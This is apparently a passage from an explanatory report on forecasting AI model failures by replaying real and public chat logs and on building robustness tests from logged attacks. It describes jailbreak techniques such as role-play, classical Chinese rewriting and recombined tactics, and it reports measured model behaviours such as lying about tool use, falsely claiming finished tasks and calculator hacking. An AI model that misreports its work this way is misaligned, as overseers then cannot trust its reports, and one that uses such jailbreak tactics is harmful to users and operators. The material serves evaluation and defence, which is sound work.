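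More computing power allows larger samples, and a sample ten times as large can find behaviours ten times as rare. Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards. The replay generates only one answer per conversation, but a model can answer the same message differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular message without generating a huge number of answers. This matters when attackers send the same message many times.

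### What carries over to deliberate attacks

Williams and colleagues did not separate attacks from other conversations. None of their 20 categories is for jailbreaks or prompt injections. A harassing answer counts the same whether it follows an hour of jailbreak attempts or an innocent request for a joke.

The overall rate therefore doesn't measure how well a model resists attack. If one message in 1,000 is an attack and 5% of attacks work, there are 5 failures per 100,000 messages. The rate would be the same if one message in 10,000 were an attack and half of the attacks worked.

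A forecast can also be accurate overall but far off about attacks. Suppose attacks cause 5 failures per 100,000 messages and innocent requests cause 95. If attackers find a new jailbreak after the release and succeed four times as often, the total rises from 100 to 115. A forecast of 100 would be off by a factor of only 1.15, a smaller error than the study's typical forecast had.

The error from changed conversations is likely to be larger for attacks, because attackers change what they ask when a new model refuses slightly more often, and most users don't. A replay is a static test, so it leaves out attackers' next attempts. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That may hold for average traffic but not for attackers, who in the email competition often failed dozens of times before they succeeded.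 A developer may also have trained the new model to resist the attacks in its logs. The replay would then show fewer successful attacks even if new attacks work as well as the old ones did.

The exclusions probably remove many attackers too. Someone who wants help with a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share data, and a criminal who automates attacks would probably use the API. A prompt injection may arrive in an attached file, which the study also excludes.

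For some kinds of harm, the overall rate may still matter most. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, writes that he doesn't care much whether people can jailbreak a model into hateful statements as long as such statements are rare in practice. That is reasonable because anyone can write hateful statements without a model, but the same reasoning is much weaker for help with a biological weapon, where one success could be a disaster and replayed conversations would almost certainly contain no examples.

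OpenAI describes replaying production conversations as a complement to adversarial tests and red-teaming, not a replacement. Its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 report jailbreaks separately, using a test derived from red-teaming in which the attacker adapts over several turns. They also include tests of known prompt injections. For GPT-5.4, those injections came from data OpenAI had used to train the model, and the company warns that the results don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

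The finding about selected samples probably does apply to attacks, and so does the weakness of a test with no failures. If no old jailbreaks work on a model, its developer can't tell whether the model is safe or the jailbreaks are out of date.

OpenAI could use data it already has to check how well replay predicts attacks. It could label the hostile conversations in a random sample, forecast the failure rate for those alone, and compare that forecast with the actual rate in each week after a release. A forecast that was accurate in the first week but too low by the fourth would suggest that attackers had adapted to the new model.

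## Public chat logs as a substitute for private ones

Nobody outside OpenAI can run that check, because AI companies rarely let outsiders see their users' conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* does not list user conversations as part of that access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

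Outsiders can instead replay conversations that people have agreed to make public. OpenAI tested how well this works with a collection called WildChat.

### Where WildChat's conversations came from

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 through two free chatbots they put on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5, which accounted for about three quarters of the conversations, and the other ran on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the collection of their data and then confirm separately that the team could publish it.

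The logged conversations average 2.5 exchanges, and 59% have only one. In the sample that OpenAI later used, 3% of conversations consisted of a single greeting.

The users were also unusual. Zhao and colleagues think that many worked in computing or came from Reddit forums that had shared the link, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would avoid making elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned. Ten percent of users' messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two classifiers, and most of those were sexual.

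WildChat also contains real jailbreaks, many of them exact copies of text circulating online. The seven most prominent templates appear about 9,800 times. The template with the most users (531) produced a toxic answer only 16% of the time. Another, which 211 people used 3,903 times (about 18 times each), did so 62% of the time. This fits the idea that real attackers copy and repeat prompts, but anyone who counts well-known templates will always find copying. People seeking sexual stories also may not behave like criminals.

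A newer version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but is not clearly better for this purpose. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the dataset's public release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which probably removes many successful jailbreaks. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later data from use that didn't look like conversation, so it analysed only the period before September 2024. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of users have just one conversation, so the data can rarely show how a person's attempts change over weeks.

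### How well WildChat predicted real failures

Williams and colleagues gave 100,000 random WildChat conversations to each of three OpenAI models, using the same replay method as with the private logs. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

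The average error of 2.44 from replaying WildChat is better than one might expect from two-year-old conversations with much weaker models. But an outsider can now make a simpler forecast for OpenAI's models, because the paper publishes their real failure rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates to forecast GPT-5.4's gives an average error of 1.8 or 2.0, depending on the kind of average. The comparison is rough because the 2.44 covers three models, but it suggests that using the last published rates would work at least as well as replaying WildChat.

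WildChat would be more valuable for companies that publish no such rates, but nobody has tested it against their production traffic. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts other companies' models as well, since it consists of conversations with older OpenAI models.

### Why OpenAI published two sets of figures

Sheahan and Carroll report larger errors in their June 2026 post than the July paper does.

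| | July paper | June post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | the same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Behaviours tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Average error, all behaviours | 2.44 | – |
| Average error, misalignment, grader sees reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error, misalignment, reasoning hidden | 3.1 | 4.0 |

"Misalignment" here means the tracked behaviours other than disallowed content. The post's wording leaves some doubt about whether its averages cover only these behaviours.

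The dates don't explain the gap, since OpenAI published the 2.44 figure in a summary on the same day as the post. Sheahan and Carroll say their numbers may differ "slightly" from the paper's because they analysed more models. But if the averages are otherwise comparable, the errors for GPT-5 and o3 must have averaged 5 or 6 to raise the overall figure from 2.5 to 3.6. This suggests that WildChat's accuracy depends heavily on the model, and that 2.44 may understate the error for a model outside the three in the paper.

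Companies usually hide a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out its answer, so an outside grader sees only the answer and perhaps the tool calls. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error by about a tenth in the post and a quarter in the paper. The paper's increase was not statistically significant, but with so few behaviours a real effect could easily go undetected.

Accuracy also fell much more for some behaviours than the average suggests. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning marked it as a guess. OpenAI defines invented facts as claims that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue, so a grader without the reasoning is measuring something slightly different.

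### Agent-related failures

Sheahan and Carroll classed six of their 19 behaviours as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report that errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other 13.

The post doesn't explain how it calculated the figure of 37, which can't describe a typical forecast. The post says that 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Agent-related behaviours account for nearly a third of the forecasts, so most of those must have been within that range too. A few enormous misses could have produced the 37. The figure shows that WildChat can fail badly on these behaviours, but it doesn't measure the usual error.

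This is probably because WildChat's users were talking to models without tools such as web search, as *Search Arena* (2025) points out. The replayed models had tools but less reason to use them in these conversations. For example, a model is unlikely to lie about finishing a long coding job if no user asks for one.

WildChat did reproduce one tool-related failure, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. It was about as common in the replay as in production, even though the conversations were older than both the model and the behaviour. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it. The production data came from ChatGPT, though, so the test doesn't show how well WildChat would predict failures in products that work on their own for hours.

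### A synthetic audit with almost the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll also report some of the best evidence against the view that synthetic tests mislead. They compared WildChat with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that uses no real conversations. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes how one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates everything in it, including the user and tool responses. For instance, the auditor might play the operator of a shopping assistant on the dark web. It tries to make the target model misbehave, and another model judges the transcript.

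For the comparison, 15 models from four companies each answered 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each answer contained misaligned behaviour. The Petri results came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by Leike, a researcher at Anthropic. Some points on the chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented. Eleven models appeared in both sets.

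The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, where 1 means identical orders. They had the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models. If there were no ties, one model's position must have differed by two places between the rankings, and the two models it passed must have differed by one place each.

The results are very close, even though one test used mostly short, harmless requests from 2023 and 2024 and the other used invented situations meant to provoke serious misconduct. A buyer choosing among these models would have made nearly the same choice using either test.

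Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two tests agree, and say they don't know which is right. One is that ordinary conversations reveal a model's general tendency to behave safely, which also governs what it does when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case both tests measure general quality, and little can be learned from either about rare, serious failures.

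A shared trend over time could also explain much of the agreement. Leike reports that Anthropic's models improved with each release during 2025 and that OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Any two tests on which newer models do better will produce similar rankings, even if they measure different things. Comparing models released in the same month would be a stricter check of the agreement.

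WildChat's ranking also agreed much more closely with Petri's than with real failures. For each of 18 behaviours, Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models by their WildChat rates and by their production rates. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Some of this difference is expected, because rankings of a few models from one company on single behaviours are noisier than an overall ranking of 11 models. But only the 0.57 figure involves deployment. Nobody compared Petri's ranking with production failures, and its agreement with WildChat, an imperfect substitute for production data, doesn't show how well it predicts them.

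### Why a correct ranking can give the wrong rate

If a synthetic audit gives three models scores of 2, 2.5 and 3, their real failure rates could be 10, 11 and 12 per 100,000 answers, or 10, 100 and 1,000. The rank correlation is 1 in both cases, even though the choice of model matters far more in the second.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which uses Petri, describes its overall measure as a rating of each transcript from 1 to 10 for how concerning the model's behaviour is, so the score isn't a failure rate. A model that gets 3 in every transcript has the same average as one that gets 1 in three quarters of them and 9 in the rest, though most people would consider the second more dangerous. The auditor also chooses scenarios that are likely to cause trouble, so even the share of transcripts with a high rating wouldn't show how often users meet such behaviour.

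Petri's developers found that its absolute scores were unstable across the default mix of scenarios, while relative scores remained informative, according to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026). A developer could convert the scores into rates by fitting them to real failure rates for several models, as OpenAI did with its Challenging Prompts, but this requires production data, which outsiders lack.

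The Petri result is therefore evidence against the claim that synthetic tests rank models wrongly, at least for general behaviour. The tests may still predict failure rates poorly. AgentDojo, for example, put three models in the right order but greatly exaggerated the differences between them. The Petri result also provides little evidence about resistance to attack, because the WildChat ranking came from a random sample of mostly ordinary requests.

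### OpenAI as judge

An OpenAI model judged all the answers in the WildChat ranking, including those from OpenAI's own models. The judge wasn't told which model had written each answer, but Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it might still rate answers higher if they follow OpenAI's policies. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order.

This is a weak check for favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the same preferences. A judge from another company would have been better. The close match with a chart from an Anthropic researcher is more reassuring, since a strong bias towards OpenAI's models should have made the two rankings differ.

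No independent replication or detailed criticism of the WildChat results seems to have appeared by November 2026. Outsiders could repeat the comparison with Petri, because they can run both tests on any model that a company sells access to, but they can't repeat the comparison with production. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies test public collections of conversations against their own private data. If Anthropic or Google did this and published only the size of the errors, outsiders would learn whether WildChat works for those companies' models without any user's conversation having to leave the company.

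## How to build a robustness test from attack logs

A company that runs an AI system doesn't need WildChat, because it has logs of its own users. But it can't simply collect the attacks in those logs and run them on its next model. Most of the attacks it knows about are ones its filter caught, many are copies of each other, and their senders wrote them for the old system. A useful test has to deal with each of these problems:

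1. Sample traffic at random, as well as collecting messages that set off an alarm.
2. Label each attempt and its outcome.
3. Group near-copies.
4. Keep each attacker's attempts together and in order.
5. Split the data by date, so that the test attacks are newer than the training data.
6. Replay the test attacks on the new system.
7. Let people or programs adapt the attacks to the new system.

No published project seems to have followed all seven steps, but several have tried parts of the procedure.

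### Sampling at random and by alarm

Reading random messages is a slow way to find harmful ones because they are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation filter for hateful, sexual, violent and similar content. Only 3.4% of random production messages contained such content. Threatening hate speech made up 0.03%, so a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain fewer than one example on average.

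The team therefore chose some messages at random, some because the current filter scored them high, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain. In an experiment, the team scored 500,000 production messages, picked about 2,000 to label, retrained the filter and repeated the process. About 40% of the messages chosen this way contained undesired content, and threatening hate speech was 22 times as common as in a random sample. After three rounds, the filter was better in every category than one trained on random messages.

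Choosing messages with high or uncertain scores is a good way to find training examples but a bad way to measure how common they are. Treating the chosen messages as typical would suggest that 40% of traffic was undesired, when the actual figure was 3.4%. This method also misses attacks that the filter confidently scores as harmless. Randomly chosen messages can include those attacks, so a test needs them even though most will contain no attack.

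### How missed attacks distort the estimate

Suppose attackers send 500 attacks of type A and 500 of type B. The old filter catches 90% of type A and 10% of type B, and the operator logs only what the filter catches. When the operator replays attacks on a new system, 2% of type A and 20% of type B succeed.

| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attacks in the log | 450 | 50 | 500 |
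| Successes expected from the log | 9 | 10 | 19 of 500, or 3.8% |
| Successes expected from all attacks | 10 | 100 | 110 of 1,000, or 11% |

The log gives an estimate of 3.8%, about a third of the true 11%. Its success rate for each type is correct, but type B makes up a tenth of the log and half of the real attacks. The operator can correct the estimate by dividing each type's logged count by its catch rate. This gives 500 attacks of each type (450 / 0.9 and 50 / 0.1), and weighting the success rates by these counts gives 11%.

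The operator can estimate the catch rates with a random audit of the messages that the filter passed, because alarms don't show how many attacks it missed. Suppose the 1,000 attacks arrived among a million messages, and staff read one in a hundred of the messages that the filter passed, or about 10,000. They should find about five of the 500 missed attacks, nearly all of type B. If they find five, all of type B, each represents about 100 missed attacks, and the corrected estimate of the success rate is about 12%. With only five found, the true number of missed attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 1,170, which gives a success rate between 8% and 15%. That range is wide, but the uncorrected estimate of 3.8% falls well below it.

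The correction doesn't work for a type of attack that the filter never catches, because the operator would have to divide zero by zero. The audit may still find such attacks if the readers recognise them. But if the million messages contained 100 of them, reading one message in a hundred would miss them all 37% of the time.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for unknown types with less effort. A system at the security company Sangfor measures how far each customer message is in meaning from its ten nearest examples in the filter's training data, then groups the most distant messages. Staff review any group with at least 30 messages.

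This search looks for unfamiliar topics, while some other systems look for suspicious wording. One of them, AdaptiveGuard, never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text. Its F1 scores on them were 19 and 70, compared with 99 on both for Sangfor's updated filter. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Sangfor's search would still miss a rare attack or one that resembles harmless training messages, so it can't replace reading messages at random.

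Consent and privacy rules remove some attackers before sampling starts, as they probably did in OpenAI's replay study. A random audit of the remaining traffic can't correct for this, because it leaves out the same people. If the company's privacy terms allow it, a filter could count suspected attacks in the excluded traffic and keep only the totals, which would at least show whether attacks are more common there.

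### Labelling attempts and outcomes

Labellers have to decide whether each message was an attack and, if so, what kind it was and what happened. The filter may have blocked it, the model may have refused, or the model may have given a useless or harmful answer. If the filter blocked the message, the log contains no answer, so nobody knows whether the attack would have worked. The success rates in the example above therefore have to come from replay.

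Checking labels at random doesn't work well when attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a labeller who marks everything as harmless is right 99.9% of the time. Markov and colleagues instead checked ten messages in each category that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the filter had scored above 50%. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the half it hadn't seen. They then checked some of the messages where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of those were labelling mistakes, they had all the disagreements relabelled.

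These checks find many ordinary mistakes, but they rely on the models to flag which labels to review. If the labeller and the models all mistake an attack for a harmless message, the wrong label stays. At least some of the random sample therefore needs a second reader who hasn't seen the filter's score.

### Near-copies and repeated attempts

One user or program can account for much of a log, as on the decoy servers that imitated Ollama. Grouping near-copies keeps such a sender from dominating the test, but the operator should record how many messages and senders each group had, because nobody can work out how common an attack was without those numbers.

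Near-copies can also have very different success rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times by a language model without adding a jailbreak. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most successful of the 25 versions raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, though a typical change would be smaller. A test that keeps only one message from each group of near-copies could easily pick an unusually weak or strong version, so it is safer to replay several and average the results.

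Grouping attempts by person shows how many attempts came before a success, which matters as much as the success rate. Privacy protection can make this difficult. Williams and colleagues removed account-linked identifiers from OpenAI's conversations before using them, which is good practice but prevents anyone from following an attacker across conversations. An operator could instead replace each account name with a random code before the analysis and delete the key afterwards, but an attacker who uses five accounts would still look like five attackers who each gave up early.

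### Splitting by date

A developer who trains a filter on some of the logged attacks has to test it on others. If the developer divides them at random, copies of the same attack end up in both the training and test sets, and the filter's test score includes attacks it was trained on.

The rewording study has this problem. It used 30% of its 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts matched well. But the split was random and each original request had 25 versions, so nearly all of the "unseen" requests must have shared an original with a request in the 30%. The result is weak evidence that the method would work on new requests.

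Splitting the logs by date is closer to what happens after a release. It would also reveal a decline like the one Piet and colleagues found in their jailbreak filter. Some old attacks will reappear after the cut-off date, and the developer should keep them because real attackers reuse old material. It is better to report two results, one for all later attacks and one for attacks that first appeared after the cut-off. The first is the better forecast, and the second shows how the system would perform if attackers stopped reusing old attacks.

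The test period also needs to be long enough. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from 7 to 21 days after its release. That window is reasonable for ordinary use but would miss an attack that took a month to develop.

An attack is no longer a fair test of a system that has been trained on it. Sangfor built its test sets from live traffic that its filter had let through, and left out the examples it had used to generate training data. But Ming and colleagues don't mention splitting the traffic by date. Sangfor also released a new filter only if it scored at least 95 on the new threat, and two of the six filters in the paper needed an extra stage of training to reach that score. Sangfor seems to have used the same test sets for this decision and for the published results. If so, the published scores are probably somewhat too high, because the company kept training until the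 filter passed.

Maple and colleagues recommend telling developers what kind of failure a benchmark found while keeping the exact attacks private, with controlled access for auditors. Logs make this easier because they keep supplying new attacks. A developer can train on last quarter's test attacks and build the next test from attacks logged this quarter.

### Replaying attacks on the new system

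A model can answer the same message differently each time, so each attack needs several runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small open models on 313 plain harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

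Some of these may be mistakes by the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63% of the requests. But Olmo-3-7B, another of the five, had a rate of only 18%, so the judge's error rate on refusals is probably lower than that. A developer who runs attacks thousands of times should still have people read the rare successes.

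Logged attacks also reflect the old system's defences, which makes a new system tested on them look safer than it is. If the old filter blocked a trick every time, people may have stopped using it, and the log will contain few examples even if the trick would work on the new system. The log will also contain many examples of attacks that worked on the old system, but the developer has probably fixed those weaknesses since.

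Conversations are also hard to replay, because an attacker's second message often depends on the answer to the first. A tester can keep the old model's answers and have the new model write only the last one, as OpenAI did, but with the new model, the conversation might never have got that far. The tester can instead have the new model write every answer, but then the attacker's recorded messages may no longer make sense.

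The largest error comes from attackers who would have kept trying. Suppose 100 attackers each succeeded against the old system on their third attempt. In replay, the new system refuses all three recorded attempts by 70 of them, so its failure rate appears to be 30%. The log contains no fourth attempts because the attackers stopped once they succeeded. If those 70 had each made 20 more attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, about 45 of them would have succeeded, and the real failure rate would be about 75%.

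### Adapting and recombining logged attacks

The last step is to have testers make those missing attempts. They can start from the logged attacks and change them in response to the new system's refusals. The log can help set a realistic number of attempts. If the most persistent tenth of real attackers made at least 40 attempts, each tester should get at least 40 too, with about the same feedback a user would see.

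Programs can also produce variations from logged attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a project by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, which worked as follows:

1. The team collected about 17,000 messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations.
2. It read about 200 of them and identified 35 tactics, such as hiding a harmful request in a joke.
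3. GPT-4 searched the messages for these and other tactics, and found about 105,000 examples. A program grouped them into about 5,700 distinct tactics.
4. A language model combined randomly chosen tactics to disguise new harmful requests, and two filters removed attempts that had drifted off topic or become harmless.

On one version of GPT-4, these attacks succeeded for 79.9% of 159 harmful requests. PAIR, an established automated method that doesn't use logs, reached 78.6%. The difference was larger when the team looked for several distinct attacks on each request. On a score that averages the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks in 30 tries, the recombined attacks got 60.1% and PAIR got 44.9%. The main benefit of the logged tactics was therefore variety, which is useful in a test because a developer who knows of only one attack on a request may fix it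 and think the problem is solved.

The collection has clear biases, though. It used only single-exchange conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the message or the answer. In an earlier test on Vicuna messages, this tool (possibly a different version) missed about nine jailbreaks in ten. The team then kept only messages that drew a harmful answer from a small open model, so tactics that failed on that model are missing. Because the program picks tactics at random, the success rate of the new attacks doesn't predict how often real users will succeed.

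Ming and colleagues provide a rare comparison of logged and synthetic attacks that use the same technique. They tested filters against three jailbreak techniques (rewriting requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and hiding requests in mathematical notation), using both live messages from Sangfor's customers and attacks they reproduced from research papers. On the classical Chinese attacks, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 93 with live messages but 61 with reproduced ones, while LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 59 and 71, so a buyer choosing between the two would have picked a different filter depending on the test.

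The rankings didn't always differ so much. Across the study's eight open filters, the published scores give a rank correlation between live and reproduced attacks of about 0.52 for classical Chinese, 0.66 for role-play and 0.83 for mathematical notation. These figures are rough because there are so few filters. The scores also depend on how many harmless messages each test set contains, so the differences don't come only from the attacks. Even so, a test seems able to include the right technique and still rank the filters incorrectly.

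Developers can also combine recorded and synthetic examples in training. Markov and colleagues trained their moderation filter on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and then 60,000 labelled production messages. The table gives each version's score, out of 1, on other production messages.

| Category | Public examples | With synthetic examples added | With production messages also added |
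|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples helped in three of these four categories, but the production messages helped far more in all four. The production messages had an advantage because they came from the same traffic as the test messages, which is also why a developer would want to use them. The comparison covers undesired content in general, so it may not hold for deliberate attacks. Outsiders can't check these scores because OpenAI couldn't release the production test set for privacy and legal reasons.

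### Forecasting from a small sample

Even a well-built test may contain only a few hundred attacks, while a popular system may receive millions. An attack that fails once may still have a small chance of working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied failed attacks and tried to use these chances to predict how dangerous the worst attack in a much larger set would be.

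The method relies on a regular pattern in how the most effective attack's chance of success rises with the number of attacks. Suppose the most effective of 100 attacks works once in 10⁶ tries, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third each time the number of attacks grows tenfold, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 attacks and 1.8 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 attacks would then work about 1.7% of the time. The team fitted the trend to the ten highest chances of success in the sample.

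Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

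These results are promising, but they come from favourable conditions. A Claude model wrote all the requests, so the small and large sets had exactly the same mix. Jones and colleagues assume that the mix also stays the same in deployment and that attackers don't adapt. Using logged attacks could make the starting sample more realistic, but future attackers may still behave differently from past ones. In most tests, the team also measured only the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes many more samples.

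*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to make that second measurement, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. The method alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then counts each answer for less according to how much the alteration raised its probability. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each counts as a thousandth, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original model is 0.05 / 500, or one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

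A newer method, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, samples only from the original model and devotes more computation to unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that such methods solve a different problem from that of Jones and colleagues. The sampling methods measure how likely a particular rare event is, while Jones and colleagues forecast when rare failures will start to appear as use grows. A developer could use both, by measuring the small chance that each attack in a random sample from the logs produces a harmful answer and then extrapolating to the expected number of attacks.

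### Choosing a test for each question

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Can a certain attack work at all? | A synthetic attack, since one confirmed success is enough |
| Did a change to the system help against known attacks? | The same fixed attacks before and after the change |
| How often will attacks like the recent ones succeed? | Replay of logged attacks, with the counts corrected by random audits |
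| Can a filter handle attacks newer than its training data? | Logged attacks split by date |
| How many attempts does a persistent attacker need? | People or programs that adapt their attacks to the new system |
| How bad might the worst of a million similar attacks be? | A forecast from repeated runs of a smaller sample |
| What could happen with a new tool or a harm that nobody has attempted? | Synthetic attacks and red-teaming |

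A developer who needs answers to several of these questions should report the results for each one separately. If a test mixes 900 logged attacks with 100 synthetic ones about biological weapons, a combined success rate of 2% could mean that 20 logged pranks worked or that 20 weapons requests did. The developer mainly needs to know how often the pranks will succeed, but a single successful weapons request is reason enough to fix the system before release, even if no such request has appeared in the logs.
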